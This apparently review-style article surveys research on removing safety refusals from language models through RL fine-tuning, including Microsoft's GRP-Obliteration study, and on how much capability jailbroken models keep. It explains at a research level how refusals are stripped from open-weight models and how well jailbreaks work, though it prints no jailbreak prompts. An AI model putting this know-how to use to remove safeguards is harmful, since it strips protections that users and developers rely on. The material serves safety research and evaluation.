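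Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage with RL. It could teach safety to models that had never had it, but could not restore it in models whose safety behaviour their method had removed. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, repaired accidental losses with ten safety examples. One possible explanation is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If a model no longer refuses at all, every answer in a group gets the same low safety score, which leaves no learning signal. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because the refusals come from the training data rather than the model.

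### Microsoft's fifteen models

In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft published *GRP-Obliteration*, the broadest study of the method so far. They used GRPO, with a large language model as the judge, to remove safety behaviour from fifteen open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models came from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The researchers trained each model twice, once on a set of harmful prompts and once on a single prompt.

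Average compliance on HarmBench across the fifteen models rose from 25% to 91% with the full set and to 90% with the single prompt. The starting average is high because some models started with little safety behaviour. One DeepSeek model already complied with 66% of the requests. GPT-OSS-20B rose from zero to 87% in one version and 96% in the other.

The loss of safety also spread well beyond the subject of the training prompt. In a blog post about the study, Microsoft calls the prompt relatively mild and notes that it mentions neither violence nor illegal activity. Russinovich and colleagues measured this spread with SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of these requests and refused every one in most categories. After training on the single prompt, it complied with 93% overall and at least 60% in every category. The breadth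 of the change suggests that the model lost a general tendency to refuse rather than learned to answer one kind of request. The researchers also found related changes inside the models.

The effect spread less to other categories in an image generator. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion to produce one category of harmful image, and the share of harmful results in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%. In two other categories the increases were smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a language model has already learned from its pretraining text how to answer most harmful requests, so removing its refusals exposes that ability. An image generator may never have learned to draw some kinds of harmful picture, in which case removing its safety training would not make it produce them.

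The researchers did not publish their code, because of the risk of misuse, and offer access only on request for legitimate research.

They compared their method with two others that suppress refusals by editing a model's weights directly. They scored each method by multiplying the rate of harmful compliance by the share of the original utility that survived, so a method that damaged the model scored lower. Their method averaged 81% with the full set of prompts and 79% with one prompt, while the two weight-editing methods averaged 69% and 58%. These results favour judge-based training over weight editing. The comparison didn't include supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't add to the evidence on whether judge-based training preserves more ability than imitation does.

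### What the utility averages hide

Russinovich and colleagues report that their main version typically kept utility within a few percent of the original model's. They used six benchmarks. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, these were HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions). Their results for individual models give these averages over all fifteen:

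| Benchmark | Original models | Trained on the full set | Trained on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| HellaSwag | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.5 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.7 | 55.6 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| IFEval | 62.5 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| All six | 68.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 |

The bottom row supports the claim, since the average falls by less than a point in one version and by about two points in the other. But the changes differ a lot between benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande held steady or rose, while the single-prompt version lost four points on GSM8K and more than eight on IFEval, which tests instruction following. IFEval scores fell in thirteen of the fifteen models.

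GPT-OSS-20B's average score concealed a large loss on one benchmark. Its mean over the six benchmarks was 58.7 before training on the single prompt and 58.8 after, but its IFEval score fell from 68.8 to 56.2. (A chart in the paper shows the second figure as 59, which would still be a loss of about ten points.) Gains of five points on MMLU and seven on HellaSwag helped offset this loss. The original model had scored only 49.5 and 40.0 on those two tests, well below most of the smaller models, so the gains may reflect a poor fit between the model and the tests more than any new knowledge.

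Other models lost more. After training on the single prompt, one of the DeepSeek models dropped from 58.6 to 25.0 on IFEval, and Qwen2.5-7B from 72.5 to 52.5. Qwen3-14B kept its MMLU score but fell from 92.1 to 70.6 on GSM8K. A user would notice losses like these, because a model that fails to follow half its instructions is hard to use for anything that needs a fixed format.

The version trained on the full set of prompts did better, and most of its losses were in the Ministral family. On GSM8K, the four Ministral models lost an average of nearly 12 points, while the other eleven models gained about half a point on average. The claim of preserved utility therefore holds up well for most models in this version, poorly for the Ministral family, and only on average for the single-prompt version. The researchers also tuned the training for each model family to avoid losing utility, so a less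 careful attempt would probably lose more.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the averaging. The same pattern was much starker in Shi and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, including a 45-point fall on IFEval. The average fall was only 0.4 points on MMLU, where they took the listed option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. A model can stop writing full, careful answers and still pick the right option from a list, so a study that measured utility only with multiple-choice tests would have missed nearly all of the decline.

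### Safety scores can mislead too

Classifiers that decide whether an answer is harmful can also mislabel answers from damaged models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data, some of it multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Some of the resulting models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe. The researchers conclude that these labels reflected a lack of ability rather than a lack of safety.

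Russinovich and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, for three of their five safety benchmarks, and their results contain what looks like the same error. One of the weight-editing methods left a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model almost useless, cutting its GSM8K score from 84.8% to 1.7%. Llama Guard 3 classified between 85% and 90% of this model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. The other two benchmarks, which have their own evaluators, put its harmful compliance at 0% and 0.8%. The low figures are much easier to believe, because a model that can hardly do arithmetic was probably not giving expert advice on committing crimes.

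The main finding holds despite this error, because the models trained with a judge lost much of their safety on all five benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, which doesn't use Llama Guard 3, no model ended below 76% in either version. Figures were lower on StrongREJECT, whose evaluator gives partial credit. The average there rose from 14% to 64% after training on the full set and to 59% after training on one prompt. The gap between these figures and the 90% on HarmBench suggests that a fair number of the answers complied but weren't much help.

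Feng and colleagues compared classifiers with human judgements of 480 answers. They found that Llama Guard 3 flagged many safe answers as harmful, and chose a different classifier for their main results. They also had a larger model rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each harmful answer would be to the person asking. On HarmBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 9.0 after score-based training and between 5.4 and 7.5 after the three supervised runs. The gap between the two methods was clearer by this measure than by the count of unsafe answers, which put score-based training only one point ahead of the most aggressive supervised run.

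### Larger models and longer tasks

None of the three studies trained a model with more than 20 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more, and the results give little basis for predicting what would happen to them. Within Microsoft's sample, the larger model of a family did not reliably keep more of its ability. Qwen3-14B lost more than 21 points on GSM8K after training on the single prompt, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost only one.

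The utility tests are also short. A GSM8K problem takes a few lines of working and an MMLU question takes one letter, whereas the best models of 2026 work on software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Small losses in accuracy add up over that many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts, compared with 13% if it gets each step right 98% of the time. A benchmark of 500 questions can't reliably detect a one-point difference, because chance can move the score by that much. A model could therefore match its original on every benchmark in these studies and still fail far more often at long tasks, including harmful ones. Feng and colleagues call for a benchmark of how well models can carry out complex and dangerous tasks, and describe their own specialist-knowledge test as only a preliminary attempt.

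## Why other abilities survive the training

Removing refusals did not ruin other abilities, such as arithmetic, in most of the models trained on scores, at least on short tests. It could easily have done so, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers have offered two explanations. The first is that a model changes less when it learns from its own answers than when it copies somebody else's. The second is that safety behaviour may be a thin layer over knowledge that safety training hardly changed. The evidence for the first explanation comes from ordinary tasks such as maths and chemistry, so applying it to the removal of safety behaviour is an inference.

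### The nearest way to be right

Suppose a model taking a quiz has to name a fruit that doesn't start with a vowel. It answers "apple" with probability 0.7, "banana" with 0.2 and "cherry" with 0.1. Banana and cherry are correct, so the model is right 30% of the time.

One way to fix this is to let the model answer many times, throw away every "apple" and train it on what remains. Banana comes up twice as often as cherry, so the model ends up giving them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Another way is to have it imitate a teacher who always answers "cherry". Both methods lead to full marks, but imitating the teacher moves the model further. With the trained model's probabilities first, as in GRPO's penalty, the KL divergences from the original are:

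own accepted answers: 2/3 × ln(0.667 / 0.2) + 1/3 × ln(0.333 / 0.1) = ln(1 / 0.3) = 1.20

imitating "cherry": 1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30

Training the model on its own accepted answers makes banana and cherry each 3.33 times as probable, so the ratio between them stays the same. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that no other distribution that avoids the wrong answers has a lower divergence from the original. They also prove that RL with right-or-wrong scores ends at the nearest solution the model can represent, but only under mathematical conditions that real neural networks don't strictly meet.

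Training a model to imitate example answers doesn't have to change it more than training it on its own answers. If the examples were "banana" two-thirds of the time and "cherry" otherwise, both methods would have the same result. But people who write examples rarely know which acceptable answers the model already prefers.

### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

A shorter move is only useful if it does less damage. To test whether it does, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and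 a programming test.

The models trained with GRPO improved on the new task while their old scores barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but lowered the old scores substantially, and in maths even a small gain came with a large drop. A robot-control model showed the same pattern when researchers trained it to pick up a can and then tested it on opening and closing drawers. Using a larger model didn't help much, since supervised fine-tuning led to the same trade-off in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

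The researchers then looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets. This takes far more training runs than anyone can afford with language models, so they used a tiny network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They trained it further on telling even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a label for an even image, and checked how much it forgot about clothes. With roughly 500 runs for each method, they could compare many candidates:

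| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 96% |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 93% |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) | 80% |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 34% to 58% |
| Size of the change in internal activity, two measures | 52% to 55% |

All the distances between distributions are measured on prompts for the new task, so a developer could compute them without data from the old tasks.

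The divergence that predicts best puts the original model's probabilities first, whereas the proof about the nearest solution puts the trained model's first. In the fruit example, putting the original's first makes the divergence infinite, because the original often outputs "apple" and the trained model never does. If each trained model kept a probability of 0.01 for every answer it had learned to avoid, the divergence would be 2.62 for the model's own accepted answers and 3.34 for "cherry". This is the same order as before, but the two directions don't always agree so well.

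The correlation might still have some other cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues changed the distance directly. For each digit, they worked out the labels that would make the network fully correct with the smallest KL divergence, then trained it on those labels with supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with RL preserved old abilities about as well as RL itself. How much a model forgets during supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on which answers it learns to imitate.

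In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their measurements. They also acknowledge that nobody knows why a large shift on a new task disturbs old abilities, and that the pattern might not hold in the largest models.

### Own answers matter, but the distance may not explain why

Another team reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data, and a different one about distance. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four small models on following instructions, on MMLU questions or on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a much larger Llama model. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, which included competition maths and two tests of safety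 behaviour. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
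| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop is a small improvement. Supervised fine-tuning also damaged ordinary conversation. Before training, a judge preferred the Llama model's replies over GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, that rate fell to zero, perhaps because the model had started to treat every message as an arithmetic puzzle. After GRPO instead, it was 42.0%.

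Chen and colleagues tested which differences between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning affect forgetting. Removing the explicit KL penalty made little difference to the balance between gains and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. An older RL method without GRPO's advantage calculation learned less, but it also forgot far less than supervised fine-tuning did. They therefore attributed the protection of old abilities to on-policy data rather than the explicit penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues had reached the same view in their chemistry experiment, where training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, and adding wrong answers to an off-policy method didn't help.

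The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the models had written before training began, and the models still forgot a lot. When the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing.

This fits poorly with the fruit example, in which one round of the original model's own answers was enough. A likely reason is that a real answer is hundreds of tokens long. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, a tiny fraction of those the model might have written, and supervised fine-tuning makes those exact answers more probable. The model drifts towards the wording of this small sample, whereas the theory assumes that it matches its whole range of acceptable answers.

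The divergences Chen and colleagues measured fit that account to some extent. (Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they put the original model first when computing the divergence.) In a small Llama model trained on MMLU questions, the divergence was 39.3 after training on the original model's answers and only 4.1 after GRPO. But the divergence predicted losses on other tasks poorly when they compared one kind of supervised fine-tuning with another. A small Qwen model trained on its own earlier answers had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it was trained on the larger model's answers instead, the divergence was 9.2 but it lost only 11.9 points.

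Across all their models and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, well below the 71% in the other study. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line and estimated divergence from only 100 examples. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found a moderate link on one dataset, but on another, models that diverged further often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each of its correlations rests on six data points. The safest reading is that KL divergence separates on-policy training from imitation quite well but doesn't reliably rank one imitation run against another.

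Chen and colleagues offer a different account of why on-policy data helps. They compare the model in training with an ideal model, which is the original model reweighted towards high-scoring outputs. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence with the ideal model as the first argument, and RL minimises it with the trained model as the first argument. The usual expectation favours supervised fine-tuning, because its order of arguments heavily penalises the trained model for dropping anything the ideal model would say.

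Simulations compared supervised fine-tuning with RL, using simple bell curves to represent the model. When a single curve had to stretch from old knowledge to a new task, supervised fine-tuning lost slightly less of the old knowledge than RL did, 0.64 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, RL moved the second curve to fit the task and barely changed the first. Supervised fine-tuning took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12. A language model has learned many kinds of text, so the version with two curves is probably closer to reality. Even in that version, RL caused forgetting once the new target was far enough from the model's starting point.

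*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a similar result for RL when the old and new behaviour hardly overlap. But its comparison gives RL an advantage from the start, because RL's target explicitly includes the old behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning trains only on new data. Mixing old examples into that data prevents the worst of the forgetting.

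### When correct examples teach bad habits

None of this explains how copying correct answers could make a model wrong about something it used to know. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all correctly answer 2 + 2, but a teacher may always use the same one. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the teacher's preferred wording along with the arithmetic. RL scores all three equally, so a model that starts without a preference doesn't acquire one.

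In the mathematical model, the score of each possible answer has one part for meaning and one for style. Training a model to copy the teacher raises the style score of the wording the teacher favours, and the increase depends on features that the new task's prompts share. An old prompt with those features can get the same kind of increase. If the teacher strongly favours one wording for "yes" but has no strong preference for "no", the increase can outweigh the meaning score, so that the trained model answers "yes" where it used to answer "no" correctly.

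Liang and colleagues study a linear model that produces one token. They prove that supervised fine-tuning causes errors on an old task the model had mastered, even when every example it copies is correct. These errors fade if training goes on long enough, and RL causes none under the same conditions. In simulations with a limited number of prompts, RL caused some forgetting too, but less than supervised fine-tuning at every learning rate they tried. The model in the proof is much simpler than a chatbot.

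Still, this explanation fits the biomedical and engineering experiment by Shi and colleagues, where models that had copied short answers began to give short answers to everything. RL avoids bad habits here because style doesn't affect the score. This points to a weakness in training with a judge model, where style often does affect the score.

### Reinforcement learning can forget too

On-policy training doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they used narrow tasks, or old datasets that may have been in the model's pretraining data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, ranging from medical questions to financial charts. Its average score on a set of other benchmarks fell from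 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning. The loss with GRPO was less than half as large, but 6.4 points is not negligible.

Luo and colleagues argue that researchers measure KL divergence on the wrong prompts. GRPO's penalty compares the trained model with the original on the new task, but forgetting happens on the old ones. A model can stay close to its original answers about charts and still drift on medical questions. Luo and colleagues instead measure divergence on the old tasks, with the earlier model's probabilities as the first argument, and prove that this divergence limits how much performance on those tasks can fall. In their experiments, the ordinary penalty made models learn less from each new task without reliably reducing forgetting.

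The studies of safety removal trained each model on a single aim, so results from long sequences of tasks may not be very informative about them. But the argument about prompts applies directly. Little change in a model's answers to the requests used in training is weak evidence about its arithmetic.

### Safety behaviour as a thin layer

The other explanation starts from how little safety training seems to change, an idea usually called shallow alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. The paper measured the KL divergence of the safety-trained version of a model from the original at each token of harmful answers. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had changed how the models began an answer far more than how they would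 continue a harmful one.

Refusals open in very similar ways. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Models already learn to continue a refusal from ordinary text, since people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing in question. The researchers checked this by starting the answers of models that had never had safety training with one of five refusal phrases. The phrases alone reproduced much of the effect of safety training. Depending on the phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the original Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the original Gemma.

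Qi and colleagues suggest that common training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the beginning, and it would be odd to write one that starts by helping and then stops. Similarly, once a model in RL reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful continuation, so training can rarely penalise it. The on-policy data that seems to protect a model's other abilities would therefore also leave its knowledge of harmful subjects intact.

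If safety behaviour depends mostly on the opening words of an answer, a small change should be enough to remove it. An experiment with Llama 2 roughly fits this prediction. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates of the weights, and changed its probabilities most over the first few tokens.

Safety behaviour may not be this thin in every model, because its depth depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method. The effect lasted well into the answer, with average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0. Most of the evidence for a thin layer comes from models from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have trained deeper safety behaviour into newer ones.

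### What the model still recognises

If safety behaviour is only a thin layer at the start of the answer, removing it would leave the model's recognition of harm intact. Cao and colleagues tested this in the 138 models they had fine-tuned on harmless data, using probes, which are simple formulas that read a property from a model's internal activity. They fitted each probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

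At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before fine-tuning. The gap between them was 97% to 113% of its original size in every model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the median gap was 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the rest. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

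So the models had apparently kept the distinction but made less use of it when they began to answer. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe finds information without showing that the model uses it. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the gap at the end of the request, so the distinction was not fully preserved there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that signs of recognition inside a model get clearer as a harmful answer continues, though they appear mainly at the special tokens that mark the assistant's turn.

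Microsoft's study suggests that judge-based training can change more than refusal. Russinovich and colleagues asked a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of 100 varied prompts from 0 to 9. The average rating was 7.97 before they removed the model's safety behaviour and 5.96 afterwards. Rating a request doesn't involve carrying it out, so a model that had only lost its habit of opening with "I cannot" should have given the same ratings as before. The researchers also found that the model's internal activity associated with refusal only partly overlapped with the original pattern.

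The lower ratings show that more than refusal had changed, but they don't show that the model had stopped recognising harm. An average of 5.96 is still in the upper half of the scale. If the model replies with a bare number, it chooses that number at the same point where Cao and colleagues found the drift, so it could register a request as harmful and still give a lower rating. Cao and colleagues tested the same Gemma model and found the distinction fully intact at the end of the request, but this was after supervised fine-tuning on harmless data, not RL. Applying their probes to the model that Microsoft retrained would help settle the question.

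### Fitting the explanations to safety removal

Judge-model feedback trains the model on its own answers, so the model doesn't learn to copy anyone else's habits. This explains the difference between training methods better than the idea that removing safety behaviour only changes a few opening words. If that were the whole explanation, the method wouldn't matter much, yet supervised fine-tuning cut the GSM8K score of one of Feng and colleagues' models by more than half.

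On-policy training can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't determine which abilities a model loses. The ordinary tasks in *Retaining by Doing* rewarded correct answers, and safety was among the abilities that Chen and colleagues wanted to preserve. Average losses after GRPO were close to zero. When the score rewards compliance with harmful requests, training changes safety behaviour but doesn't push the model to change abilities such as arithmetic.

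The explanations are reasonably consistent with each other. If safety behaviour is thin, removing it takes only a small change to the model, and if the model learns from its own answers, it is less likely to change in unrelated ways. But none of the forgetting studies trained a model to stop refusing. A direct test would remove safety behaviour to the same degree with both methods, then measure how much each model's behaviour on harmless prompts had changed and whether that change predicted its loss of other abilities. The uneven results in Microsoft's fifteen models, where instruction following suffered more than general knowledge, would be a good place to start.

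## How jailbreaks compare, 2024 to 2026

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing its weights. The model has to process the jailbreak along with the question every time. Fine-tuning changes the weights once, and the user can then ask in plain words. This suggests that jailbreaks should reduce a model's ability more than fine-tuning does, and until 2026 most of the evidence supported this.

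Changing a model can also bring out abilities that inputs alone don't reach. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a small Llama model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and applied eight methods meant to make it forget the subject. The score fell to 28% on average, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they tried to recover the knowledge, the best of five input attacks raised the average only to 32%, while the best of six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the weights or to the model's internal activity, raised it to 61%. The experiment tested knowledge that a developer had tried to delete, not requests that a model refuses, so it doesn't directly measure jailbreaks. But it shows that failing to find a working input is weak evidence that an ability is gone.

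### Compliance without useful answers

Early papers on jailbreaks mostly counted how often a model stopped refusing, and many reported success rates near 100%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 did respond, but when the researchers read its answers in full, they were mostly vague or incoherent.

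The StrongREJECT benchmark measures whether a jailbroken model gives useful answers to prohibited requests. Its 313 requests fall into six categories that all the major providers prohibit. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so graders can judge the answers easily, and publishing them reveals little. A judge model gives every refusal a score of 0 and scores other answers from 0 to 1 according to how specific and convincing they are. A model that agrees to help but offers nothing of substance scores about as low as one that refuses.

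To check the judge, five people rated 1,361 answers on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases, a common shortcut at the time, overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT and the classifier that comes with HarmBench were each off by 0.01.

Most jailbreaks looked much weaker by this measure. Only six of the 37 that Souly and colleagues tried on GPT-4o averaged more than 0.3. But someone who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best answer would have averaged 0.95.

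A low score could mean that the model still refused or that it answered badly. To tell which, the researchers ran two experiments in which refusal should play no part. In one, they gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model that its makers had trained to stop refusing. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless MMLU questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks best at getting ordinary models to comply tended to produce worse answers. The MMLU test had only 171 questions, and the Dolphin test relied on a judge model to grade the answers, but the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

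### The jailbreak tax

A judge's verdict is an unreliable way to measure how much ability a model loses when it is jailbroken. Few people can tell whether instructions for a dangerous task would work, and a judge model may not be able to either. Even a correct verdict wouldn't show how well the model could have answered without the jailbreak.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using maths and biology questions with known answers. Models normally answer such questions, so the researchers first had to make them refuse. They instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse the subject, or fine-tuned them on refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about crime, which triggered the model's own safety behaviour. They also made versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing the errors.

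They could then compare a model's accuracy under a jailbreak with its normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and gets 45% right under a jailbreak, the tax is (90 − 45) / 90, or 50%. Only questions that the model answers count towards jailbroken accuracy. If it still refuses 60 questions out of 100 and answers 18 of the other 40 correctly and 22 incorrectly, its jailbroken accuracy is 18 / 40, or 45%, and the tax is again 50%. The tax therefore measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak works.

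The largest loss was 91%, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. The model normally solves 93.9% of the problems, but under the worst jailbreak it solved about 8% of those it attempted.

Other methods barely lowered accuracy, and how often a jailbreak worked was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. One of the methods that lowered accuracy least got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

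The simpler jailbreaks help to rule out the explanation that teaching a model to refuse maths damaged its ability to do maths. Such damage would have lowered accuracy under every jailbreak, but accuracy returned to normal when Nikolić and colleagues overrode the instruction to refuse.

Removing the refusals by fine-tuning also largely preserved accuracy. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches, since both were tested on the same models with the same kinds of questions. It probably favours fine-tuning, because the training data consisted of correct answers in the subject being tested. The researchers had also only just added the refusals, which may be easier to remove than a developer's own safety training.

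The jailbreak behind the 91% loss was, surprisingly, one of two that Souly and colleagues had singled out as genuinely effective. The two findings could both be right. Their judge gave answers to open-ended requests higher scores for being specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be specific and convincing. A maths problem has one right answer, so a small mistake that would barely be noticeable in a page of advice makes the whole answer wrong. Harmful tasks probably include both open-ended requests and problems with one right answer.

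Accuracy losses were not reliably larger on harder problems. The same jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy by more than 80% on the most difficult MATH problems, slightly less than on grade-school ones. Nikolić and colleagues found that, for most of the jailbreaks, losses were similarly high across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

### Smaller losses in newer models

In January 2026, Anthropic reported in a post about its new safety filters that some jailbreaks had cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, from 74% to as low as 32%. Guessing gets 25%, so a model scoring 32% had little of its ability on the test left. Other jailbreaks lowered the score less, and the company took this spread as a sign that attackers could probably find ways to preserve more of the model's ability.

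A much larger study by the company's researchers followed in May. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and related science. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The questions were harmless and the models would normally answer them, so the experiment measured how much the jailbreaks lowered the models' scores rather than whether they overcame refusals. Because an attacker would try different wordings, the researchers asked each question in ten ways and reported the best-scoring way, both with and without the jailbreak.

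For three of the five benchmarks, the table gives normal accuracy followed by average accuracy under the jailbreaks. WMDP mostly tests recall of biology relevant to weapons, and CloningScenarios has multi-step problems about planning genetic experiments. The last column gives the jailbreak tax averaged over all five.

| Model | WMDP (biology) | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
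| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% → 73.8% | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% → 83.5% | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

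Nearly two-thirds of the final 7.7% tax comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost an average of only 3.5%. Extra thinking raised its jailbroken score on CloningScenarios by about 10 points but its normal score by 21, so the tax went up. Scores on this benchmark move in steps of about three points, which suggests it has only around 33 questions.

An attacker would care more about how accurate a jailbroken model still is than about the share of accuracy it lost. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. At that setting, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study.

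Performance generally suffered more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much the models' normal scores improved when they could reason before answering. The gain was about 1 point on WMDP, where the average tax across the models was 12.0%, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, where the average tax was 21.8%. Jailbreaks that added more text to the input also tended to lower scores more, which fits the idea that they compete with the question for the model's attention. The researchers call the link with reasoning suggestive. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in subject and length.

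Jailbreaks may reduce performance even more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, an agent did open-ended biology research, using tools and delegating parts of the work to other agents. It ran on a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced this score by an average of 40%. On single questions, jailbreaks had reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 8% to 15%.

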